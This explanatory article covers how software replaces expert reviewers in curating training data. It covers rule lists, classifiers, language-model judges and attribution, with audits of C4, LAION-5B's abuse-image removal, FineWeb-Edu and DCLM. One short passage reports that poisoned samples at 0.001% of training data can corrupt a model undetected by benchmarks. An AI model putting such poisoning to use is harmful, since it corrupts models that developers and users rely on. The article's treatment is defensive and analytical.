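# Automated substitutes for human expert review in training-data curation

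## What an expert reviewer decides, and what could take over

Training-data curation is choosing what a machine-learning model learns from. Developers of language models and image generators collect hundreds of millions of texts and pictures from the web, then remove some or change how much they count in training. They do this because some of the material is spam, some is duplicate, and some could teach the model things its developers don't want it to learn, such as how to draw sexual images or make a virus spread more easily. A training sample is one unit of this material, such as a web page, a question with its answer, or a picture with its caption. Curation happens before pretraining, which is the first and by far the largest training run and uses general data, and again before fine-tuning, the smaller later runs that shape how the model behaves.

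Subject experts are the natural people to make these choices, such as a virologist for virology or a teacher for school texts. There are far too few of them for the amount of data, so software now does much of the work. How well it works depends on which part of the expert's job it replaces.

### The reviewer's four tasks

An expert reviewer defines what should be removed, labels examples of it, decides on each sample in the collection, and checks the result for errors. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, an undated post about the data behind the company's image generator, describes a project that involved all four tasks. Staff wrote a specification of the violent and sexual images they wanted to remove. They collected a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then labelled more images that an early version of their filter had probably misclassified. The finished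 filter decided whether to keep each of hundreds of millions of images. To check the result, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered images, and compared their output.

The check showed that the filtered model produced less explicit imagery, but it also revealed a skew that the specification had not anticipated. For the prompt "a ceo", the filtered model drew almost nothing but men, more so than the unfiltered model. A likely cause was that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. A reviewer looking at the removed images one at a time could have approved every removal without noticing this imbalance.

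A developer can automate any of the four tasks separately. At OpenAI, people did the defining and labeling, software made the decisions, and the checking involved both, since a person picked the words and a computer counted them.

Deciding on each sample is the first task that people have to give up, because there are too many samples to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of hazardous biology if its developers remove the relevant text before pretraining. The pretraining corpus held 409,935,485 documents. At one minute each, reading them all once would take about 6.8 million hours. One person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 3,400 years, and a staff of a thousand would need almost three and a half. Even then they would be skimming, because the corpus came to about 500 billion tokens (the word fragments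 that a language model processes), or about 1,200 tokens or 900 English words per document. A keyword list cleared 91.58% of the documents, but at the same pace a single reader would still need close to 290 years for the remaining 34.5 million.

Software usually makes the decision in two steps, using what *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls a utility function and a selection mechanism. The utility function gives each sample a number, such as the likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article. The selection mechanism determines what happens to the sample based on that number, for instance keeping only samples that score above 0.9. That cut-off is the acceptance threshold, and the right value depends on how harmful it is to keep a bad sample compared with rejecting a good one.

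### Rules, classifiers, judges and attribution

A rule-based filter applies conditions that someone wrote in advance. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested a common rule that keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight, including "the", "of" and "with". The rule kept about half of the text in their sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It takes very little computation, and anyone can see why a given page failed. However, it would reject a good essay in Finnish and keep an English page with its words in random order.

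In the 1980s, rules of this sort were the usual way to sort documents by machine. They were built into expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's judgement as if-then rules. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* reproduces a sample rule of the type used in Construe, which the company Carnegie Group built for the news agency Reuters. A story goes under Wheat if it contains "wheat" and "farm", or "wheat" and "tonnes", or "bushels" and "export", or satisfies one of two further clauses. A report on maize exports in bushels would therefore be wrongly filed under Wheat. An engineer and a specialist had to write such rules together, and had to meet again whenever the categories changed, a difficulty known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The method is still used, for example in building *OmniCorpus* (2024), a corpus of web documents with their images.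 Its developers sampled documents, wrote rules against the bad ones and tested the rules on a human-annotated set for misses and false alarms, repeating the process until they had nearly 30 rules for English and 40 for Chinese.

With a classifier, the expert labels examples instead of writing rules. A learning algorithm finds features that separate the acceptable examples from the unacceptable ones, and the resulting model scores each new sample. Sebastiani argues for this approach on the grounds that people find it easier to pick out instances of a concept than to describe it in words. In a simple case, language detection, Mohri and colleagues used a small classifier to give every document a score for being English, and a threshold on that score left 28.2% of the text. The weak point is now the labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues had expert-curated examples that were nearly all scientific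 papers, and they worried that a classifier trained on them would miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or an exam question.

A language-model judge needs no labelled examples, only instructions in ordinary language. In a very small demonstration in *AutoPureData*, Vadlapati (2024) gave 100 rows of web text to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and told it to act as a content moderator and attach flags from a list that included advertisements, scams, lotteries, bias and "sensitive topics". The whole system removed 32 rows. The judge accounted for 16 of them, and a ready-made safety classifier and checks on web domains accounted for the rest. Vadlapati reported no comparison with human labels, conceded that some of the flags may be wrong, and advised that experts examine the output, so the demonstration provides little evidence of accuracy. It does show how much the results depend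 on the wording of the prompt. Six of the removed rows were flagged "sensitive topic", and an expert still has to define that flag in the prompt, including whether it covers a sober news report on a war.

Unlike the other three, data attribution estimates how much a sample changed the model's behaviour and can ignore how the sample reads. The direct method is to train the model twice, once with the sample and once without, and compare. Suppose the full model has an average error of 2.10 on a set of chemistry questions, and the error rises to 2.12 when one textbook page is missing (invented numbers). Including the page then lowered the error by 0.02. Repeating this for every document in the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues would take more than 400 million training runs, so researchers approximate. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists two of the usual tools: influence functions, which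 estimate the change without retraining, and Shapley values, which average a sample's contribution over many possible training sets. The results can differ greatly from a reader's opinion. Near-duplicates tend to get low Shapley values because each adds little to the other, although an expert who read either copy might call it excellent. Someone also has to choose the chemistry questions, and that choice reintroduces the expert's definition of quality.

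### Removing a sample or changing its weight

Once a sample has a score, the developer can remove it (filtering) or keep it and change how much it counts (reweighting). One formula covers both. Training adjusts a model so as to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training samples. With a weight wᵢ for each sample and ℓᵢ for the loss on that sample, the total is

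L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

In ordinary training, every sample has a weight of 1. Removing sample i sets wᵢ to 0, and giving it a weight of 2 has the same effect on the total as adding a second copy. Albalak and colleagues accordingly describe data mixing, which means taking more from some sources than from others, as choosing how many times each sample appears. *DataFlex* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with the general statement that selection is reweighting with weights of 0 and 1, and mixing is reweighting with one weight per domain.

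OpenAI used reweighting to correct a shift in the balance between men and women that its filters had caused. In its simplified example, a filter removes half of 100 cat photos and three quarters of 100 dog photos, leaving 50 cats and 25 dogs. Doubling the loss on every dog photo restores the balance. For real images, nobody has to name the categories. OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight, so an image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set counts four times. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% each. Reweighting can't restore a breed of dog if the filter has removed every photo of it.

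### Scoring a substitute against an expert

The simplest test of a substitute is how often it agrees with the expert, but this test is nearly useless for rare categories. Suppose an expert has labelled 950 samples benign and 50 harmful. A rater that always answers "benign" agrees with the expert on 95% of the samples but finds none of the harmful ones. A filter that flags 70 samples, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones, agrees on 96%. Other standard measures separate the two clearly. For example, recall, the share of harmful samples found, is 0% for the rater and 80% for the filter.

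| Measure | What it is | Always "benign" | The filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | share of samples with the same answer from both | 95% | 96% |
| Precision | share of flagged samples that deserve the flag | undefined (no flags) | 57% (40 of 70) |
| Recall | share of harmful samples that get a flag | 0% | 80% (40 of 50) |
| False-positive rate | share of benign samples that get a flag | 0% | 3.2% (30 of 950) |
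| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0 | 0.65 |

(For the rater that flags nothing, F1 is 0 by convention.)

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned answers at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The expert says "benign" 95% of the time and the lazy rater 100% of the time, so pₑ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. That equals pₒ, so kappa is 0. The filter says "benign" 93% of the time, so pₑ = 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.887 and kappa is (0.96 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.65.

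A filter's false-positive rate is hard to interpret without a description of the acceptable documents it was tested on. For example, O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on a set that drew on expert-curated papers. It reached a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%, for an F1 of 73.10 on a scale of 100. It missed almost nothing, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong. Those figures also imply a false-positive rate of a little over half, because many of the acceptable documents were ordinary biology papers full of the same vocabulary as the documents the list was meant to flag. Across the whole pretraining corpus, the list flagged only 8.42% of documents, so its false-positive rate there must be far lower.

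F1 weights precision and recall equally, which a developer may not want. OpenAI deliberately favoured recall, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. As a result, it discarded roughly 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule.

### How good a standard is the expert?

All of these measures treat the expert's answer as correct, but experts often disagree with one another. Sebastiani's example is a news story about Clinton at the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie, which a competent indexer could file under Politics, under Jazz, under both or under neither. Annotators also disagree about text quality. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), three annotators were unanimous on only 281 of 499 samples, and *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) reports a majority agreement of 78.5% among its human annotators. A substitute with a kappa of 0.65 against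 one expert may therefore agree with that expert about as well as a colleague would. Vadlapati concludes that manual filtering needs several reviewers per item, which would multiply the 3,400 years.

Even when experts agree, they could be wrong about how a sample affects a model, because the effect may not be visible in the text. The best evidence comes from Mohri and colleagues, who trained models of various sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers), four of the five filtered sets gave better results than the raw text throughout training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text gave better results than all five after enough training. They then added documents with the words in random order, which any human reviewer would reject. With enough training,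 these documents improved the 330-million-parameter model at every dose except the largest, eight times the size of the original sample, where the model had not yet caught up. Their explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together. If that is right, the same page can harm one model and help another, and a reviewer could not tell which by reading it, however carefully.

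It is unclear how far this holds. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predict ordinary text, and they used at most 10 billion tokens of raw data. They estimate that training without filters on a full 240-trillion-token crawl might become worthwhile at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 3 × 10²². Better prediction of ordinary text also doesn't help a developer who wants a model to know less about viruses, because that goal depends on the content of the pages.

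Deliberate sabotage is harder still for a reader to catch. Wu cites a study in which poisoned samples reliably corrupted a model when they made up 0.001% of the training data, while standard benchmark scores held steady. In a corpus of 409,935,485 documents, that share is about 4,100. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of them, and would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

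## Two public datasets audited after release: C4 and LAION-5B

Outsiders can rarely check how a developer filtered its training data. They could check C4, a collection of web text, because its makers released their scripts, and LAION-5B, a collection of links to captioned images, because its makers put the dataset itself online. The audits found that C4's fixed rules had removed harmless text and that LAION-5B's automatic classifiers had missed links to harmful images.

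### The rules behind C4

C4 is short for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Raffel and colleagues at Google made it from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used it to train a language model called T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, list its main rules:

- A page stays only if a language detector puts the probability that it is English at 0.99 or higher.
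- Within a page, a line goes if it has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Most menus and button labels fail this test.
- A page goes if it has fewer than five sentences or contains "Lorem ipsum", the dummy text that web designers use as a placeholder.
- A page goes if it contains a single word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

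Raffel and colleagues added the last rule to remove offensive language, using a list originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In C4, a false alarm removed a whole page rather than one suggestion.

### What the word list removed

Raffel and colleagues published scripts for rebuilding C4, although a full run costs thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues produced one version of C4 with every filtering rule and another with all but the word list. The word list removed any page that appears only in the second version.

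| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other rule | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All rules (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

By subtraction, the list removed 30 million pages, or 7.6% of those that had passed every other rule, and with them 42 billion tokens, or 21% of the text. The average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, and the average surviving page about 430. The rule would tend to produce such a gap whatever the pages were about, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. A thorough article on breast cancer is therefore more likely to be removed than a two-paragraph advert.

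Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 of the pages at random and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups consisted of hate speech, which the list was also supposed to catch, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

They then used 22 search patterns to find mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

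PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the list removes pages with the mention at the average rate, and a positive PMI means it removes them more often. If the list removed 8% of all pages but 24% of those with a certain word (invented numbers), the ratio would be 3 and the PMI about 1.1. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", scored highest, above racial and ethnic terms. PMI ranks the identities but doesn't give a removal rate for each. Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So the list was right about most of the pages they read, though 50 is a very small sample.

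The results for dialect are more striking. Dodge and colleagues classified pages by their language, not by who wrote them. They used an existing statistical model that had learned to associate vocabulary with populations from 60 million tweets, their locations and US census data. The model gave each page a probability for each of four categories of English, and they assigned the page to the most likely one. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining category.

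I would expect some of this gap to come from the measurement.

 

A model that learned its dialects from tweets may associate swearing with one dialect, and would then assign web pages that contain swearing to it. The list is also not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Pages labelled as African American English make up 0.07% of C4, or roughly 260,000 pages. Restoring the missing 42% would bring them to about 440,000, still only 0.11% of the larger version. Most of the shortage must come from the crawl, the other rules or the model's labelling.

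Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about minorities, but they didn't train any to test this. They did find one effect of the cleaning on T5. Its developers built its vocabulary of word fragments from the cleaned text, so the vocabulary has no entry for "sex" and the model represents the word as "s" and "ex".

### Why matching words goes wrong

A word match doesn't show who used the word or why. "Sex" occurs in pornography, in a bill on same-sex marriage and in a leaflet on contraception, and the rule treats all three alike. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, which is less offensive when they use it than when a white speaker does. A human reviewer would use the rest of the page to distinguish these cases. For the same reason, the rule misses innuendo and contempt, which often contain no listed word.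 Editing the list can't fix both errors, because adding words to catch more abuse also removes more innocent pages, and cutting words has the opposite effect.

In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) searched recent web pages for terms from a different list, the Hatebase project's lexicon of hate speech. The harmless phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches.

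Dodge and colleagues advise against filtering web data with word lists at all. That seems right when a single match deletes a page. A list does less damage when a match only sends the page to a closer check, as with O'Brien and colleagues' biology keywords.

### How LAION-5B let illegal images through

LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets. LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image on the web, its caption and other data. LAION took the links from Common Crawl and discarded pairs that got low scores from CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well an image and a text match. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset.

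LAION screened for harmful images in two ways. It used CLIP to compare images with keywords for unwanted content, and it trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image was "unsafe", which mainly meant pornographic. It published the classifier's estimate as a tag and let users decide which images to exclude. LAION described the collection as uncurated and warned that harmful content might remain even if users filtered out unsafe images with the tags.

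There were early signs that the data might include links to child sexual abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a LAION engineer wrote in 2021 that the team had tried to remove them but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry, and LAION took seven months to respond.

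David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began a systematic search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in September 2023. Viewing such images is a crime in the United States even for most researchers, so he relied mainly on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, while a perceptual hash stays much the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of known abusive images, so a match applies an earlier human decision to a new copy.

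Thiel described the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He took the entries that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely unsafe, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material. They confirmed the matches or threw them out.
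3. With the confirmed images as starting points, he searched for similar ones through their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related pictures close together. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. For images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent its highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre.
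5. He compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's own data with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers viewed no abuse content. The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008.

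These numbers are probably too low. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead, so he couldn't test images that model developers might have downloaded earlier. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. He also started with the images that had the highest unsafe scores, so he was less likely to find anything that LAION's classifier had missed. He had to prioritize because PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, and checking the whole dataset at that speed would have taken 37 years.

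Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's classifier had given most of the abuse images he found an unsafe probability above 90%. Given his starting point, this is less impressive than it sounds, but it does show that part of the failure came after classification. LAION applied no acceptance threshold that would have removed these images, and early Stable Diffusion models were then trained on them. LAION also screened by keyword, but chose the words without consulting child-safety experts. One was "underaged", a legal concept that an image model has little chance of recognising in a picture.

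### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. If LAION had deleted only the illegal links and published the rest, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of abuse images. Thiel had first hoped to clean the data but came to think that small deletions wouldn't be enough.

In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. To find the links to remove, LAION compared hashes it had calculated for its own entries in 2023 with lists from three sources, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes gave 1,129 matches, the British Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million gave 18, and Thiel's list of only 3,114 gave 1,714. LAION removed 2,236 links in total, fewer than the sum of the three counts, presumably because the lists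 overlap.

These figures qualify Thiel's claim to Hendrix that, with expert help, LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image from the start. The Canadian and British lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Thiel's search inside the dataset. LAION was matching exact hashes, which miss resized or re-saved copies. Perceptual hashes would have caught more.

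LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to potential abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead, and cites the figure to refute claims of many thousands. The bound covers only exact copies of images already on a list, so it can't be used to determine how many unknown or altered images the dataset contained.

LAION also removed far more than the matches. The main research version leaves out any entry that has an unsafe score above 0.95 and text that a keyword filter flags as suspicious. LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the matched images scored above 0.99 and, by its account, none scored below 0.95, although LAION also logged 92 images from Thiel that did. This step removed about 65 million entries, which is 1.1% of the dataset and roughly 29,000 entries for every known illegal link. Removing so many also solves the problem of the old copies, because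 anyone who compares the versions now finds the illegal links mixed in with millions of harmless ones. A stricter version, which leaves out 176 million entries, uses a threshold of 0.45 that LAION set by looking at what remained in earlier snapshots.

LAION concluded that current filters alone can't guarantee protection, and recommended that anyone collecting images from the web obtain hash lists from expert organisations. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported abuse images in another public dataset, NudeNet, which is used to train nudity detectors. Cleaning a dataset doesn't repair models already trained on the old version. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and urged people to stop distributing those without safety measures.

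### Which error is easier to find

C4's word list had poor precision, so it removed pages that should have been kept, while LAION's screening had poor recall and kept entries that should have been removed. Entries that screening missed are still in the dataset, where a user can come across them, as the person who reported one in 2022 seems to have done. Wrongly removed pages are harder to discover. Someone reading all of C4 would find no sign that a page on infant care was missing, and the page's author would not know that a filter had dropped it, so Dodge and colleagues had to go back to the raw crawl and run the rules again.

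Once an auditor has the removed text, though, over-removal is much easier to measure than the presence of illegal images. The word list removed 30 million pages, and a sample of 50 was enough to show that some of them should have been kept. LAION-5B had one validated illegal image per 5.8 million entries, so someone who looked at a million random entries would most likely have seen none. Developers could make over-removal easier to check by keeping the rejected samples, or a random portion of them, and letting others read them. They couldn't do the same with illegal images, which only a few organisations are allowed to view.

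Both audits depended on the datasets being public. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but he could examine this one only because its makers had disclosed its training data.

### Harm filters since then

Developers have mostly become less open. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and human review. They found no mention of a method for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. Google's report on Gemma briefly mentions heuristics and classifiers but doesn't give their rules or thresholds. The survey's newest models date from the end of 2024, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved since then.

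Among public datasets, Stranisci and Hardmeier name Dolma and RefinedWeb as exceptions to the trend. RefinedWeb's makers used a list of banned web addresses. Dolma's used a toxicity classifier and tested it on several dialects of English, a check that C4's word list had lacked.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. In each of five samples, they found about 128,000 mentions of people with Wikipedia entries, and they grouped these people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each of the five harm filters removed.

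| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier, as in Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

C4's list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate for men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters always affect women most. That is a little too strong, because the Hatebase list removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and Perspective removed mentions of each group at nearly the same rate. The other two filters, which select for quality, removed mentions of men more often. Part of the gap may be intended, since the most common occupation among the Western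 women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. The test removed single sentences, but C4's rule deletes the whole page, so the losses in C4 would be larger.

Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged as harmful, so two developers who both report removing toxic text may have removed largely different sentences.

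## Language-model grades in place of readers: FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

C4's word list and LAION's classifier were meant to catch harmful material. Much of the web, such as product listings and pages of search keywords, is harmless but teaches a language model very little, so developers also filter for quality, keeping the pages they expect to be most useful. A list of forbidden words can't identify those pages. A large language model can grade pages, but it is too expensive to run over trillions of words.

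To avoid running the large model on every page, curators usually have it grade a sample, train a small classifier to predict those grades, and use the classifier to score all the pages. People still write the grading instructions and choose the cut-off score, but they need to read very few pages.

### How FineWeb-Edu grades web pages

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used this method to build FineWeb-Edu (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). The company first made FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English web text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and then kept only the most educational pages. The developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already filtered their data in a similar way but had not released it.

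Hugging Face took 460,000 random pages from one snapshot and asked Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct how useful each would be for teaching in primary and grade school. The instructions told Llama to build up a score from 0 to 5, adding a point for each level that the page reached:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has adverts.
2. It covers material relevant to education, but superficially or in a disorganised way.
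3. It is coherent, introduces key concepts from school curricula and is fit for teaching, though it may be incomplete or too hard for grade-school students.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or a tutorial, has little irrelevant content and is not too advanced.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at this level, thorough and easy to follow, with nothing non-educational in it.

Llama also had to justify its total in up to 100 words. Penedo and colleagues tried several formats and found that scoring by adding points worked best. They specified school level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research-paper abstracts.

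The classifier uses an existing model to compute each page's embedding and a linear regression to turn the embedding into a score. Hugging Face trained only the regression, on 410,000 of Llama's grades. On the other 50,000 pages, with scores rounded to whole numbers and a cut-off of 3, the classifier reached an F1 of 82%. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours.

This F1 is computed against Llama's grades, so it measures how well the classifier copies Llama, not whether a teacher would agree with either of them. It is also slightly inflated, because Hugging Face used the same 50,000 pages to choose the best version of the classifier. If precision and recall were both 82%, about 18% of the text in FineWeb-Edu, or some 230 billion tokens (more than all of C4), would come from pages that Llama would have graded below 3.

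F1 can also make a grader look worse than it is. *Judging Quality Across Languages* compared several language models with human raters and found that Gemma-3-27B-IT was among the worst at giving the exact grade but did well at putting pages in the right order. A grader that always grades one point too high would get every grade wrong and still rank the pages perfectly. This error would do no harm if the developer kept the top 10% of pages, but it would let in many extra pages under a fixed cut-off like Hugging Face's.

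To choose that cut-off, Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model for each candidate value, using 28 billion tokens from the pages that passed. They then compared the models on a fixed set of tests. A cut-off of 3 gave the best average score and the best balance between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on tests such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday description.

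The filter removed about 91% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A version with a cut-off of 2 has 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), so lowering the cut-off by one point on Llama's scale keeps another 4.1 trillion tokens.

In a longer training run of 350 billion tokens, the filter raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC from 46% to 57%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, and ARC is a set of school science questions. These are large gains for a change of data alone, but a filter that selects school material should do best on school exams. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on academic benchmarks.

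### What the educational filter left out

Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in samples of the two datasets and found that FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. They also measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted text from other sources. The table gives some of the results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

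| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The improvement on research papers is surprising, since the instructions were to look for grade-school material. A possible explanation is that a page can get the third point on the scale even if it is too hard for grade-school students, and three points are enough to pass.

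Filtering made tweets in both African American English and White-aligned English harder for the model to predict, though the instructions did not call for this. The effect was larger for African American English, whose perplexity was 2.5 times that of White-aligned English before filtering and 3.0 times after. Llama may still have followed the instructions when grading each page, since very few tweets would be useful in a classroom.

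### DCLM's classifier and its rivals

DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a public benchmark for comparing filters. Participants start from the same pool of Common Crawl text, which has 240 trillion tokens in full, and train the same model with the same settings, so any difference in the results should come from the data. DCLM's developers ran 416 experiments and chose a filter that uses no language-model grades.

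*DataComp-LM* describes training fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions with their answers. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each example from the forum was a question with its top-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5 from users' votes. The negative examples were random web pages that had passed a set of rules, so they were ordinary pages and not necessarily bad ones.

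The developers compared this classifier with seven alternatives by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the data each one selected. The Core score is the average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

| Filter | What it goes by | Core |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | resemblance to the instructions and Reddit answers | 30.2 |
| Top-k average logits | a small model's confidence that the right word is among its top few choices | 29.2 |
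| Perplexity | how well a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers predicts the page | 29.0 |
| AskLLM | a language model's verdict on whether the page is suitable for training | 28.6 |
| None beyond the rules | – | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier | embeddings, as in FineWeb-Edu | 27.2 |
| Semantic deduplication | removes pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| PageRank, top 20% | how prominently other sites link to the page's site | 26.1 |

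Gaps of a few tenths mean little here, because the developers could not repeat the runs often enough to measure the random variation. AskLLM uses a language model, in this case Mistral-7B-Instruct, to judge every page. This takes far more computation than counting words, yet AskLLM still did worse than fastText, so having a language model judge the pages isn't enough. FineWeb-Edu's success may be due in large part to its prompt, in which Hugging Face asked about teaching, whereas AskLLM's prompt was a general question about whether a page was good for training.

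The choice of positive examples mattered more than most choices between methods. With a larger model (6.9 billion parameters), the instructions and Reddit answers gave a Core score of 41.0. Wikipedia gave 35.7, and a mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, similar to what OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. Most editors would probably rank Wikipedia above Reddit, so this is another case where a sensible human preference led to a worse model.

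DCLM keeps the top 10% of the pages that reach the classifier. Keeping 15% lowered the Core score from 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7. Averaged over all 53 tests, however, keeping 15% did as well as keeping 10%. After the rules, deduplication and the classifier, 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens remained.

DCLM's developers compared models of the same size, each trained on 280 billion tokens. The model trained on DCLM's data scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. But such models scored about the same when the developers tested them with Hugging Face's software, which scores a model by the probability it gives to the full text of each answer instead of just the letter. A developer who picks a filter by training models and comparing their scores may therefore pick a different one depending on how the test is scored.

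### Does agreeing with people make a better filter?

To test this, DCLM's developers had sixteen volunteers, all AI graduate students or professors, rate 499 random pages that had passed the rules and deduplication. The volunteers marked each page 0 or 1 for its usefulness in training a language model. Their instructions encouraged them to look first at the tests the models would face, and gave a recipe for noodles with shiitake mushrooms as an example of a good page and the dial-in details of a telephone prayer line as an example of a bad one.

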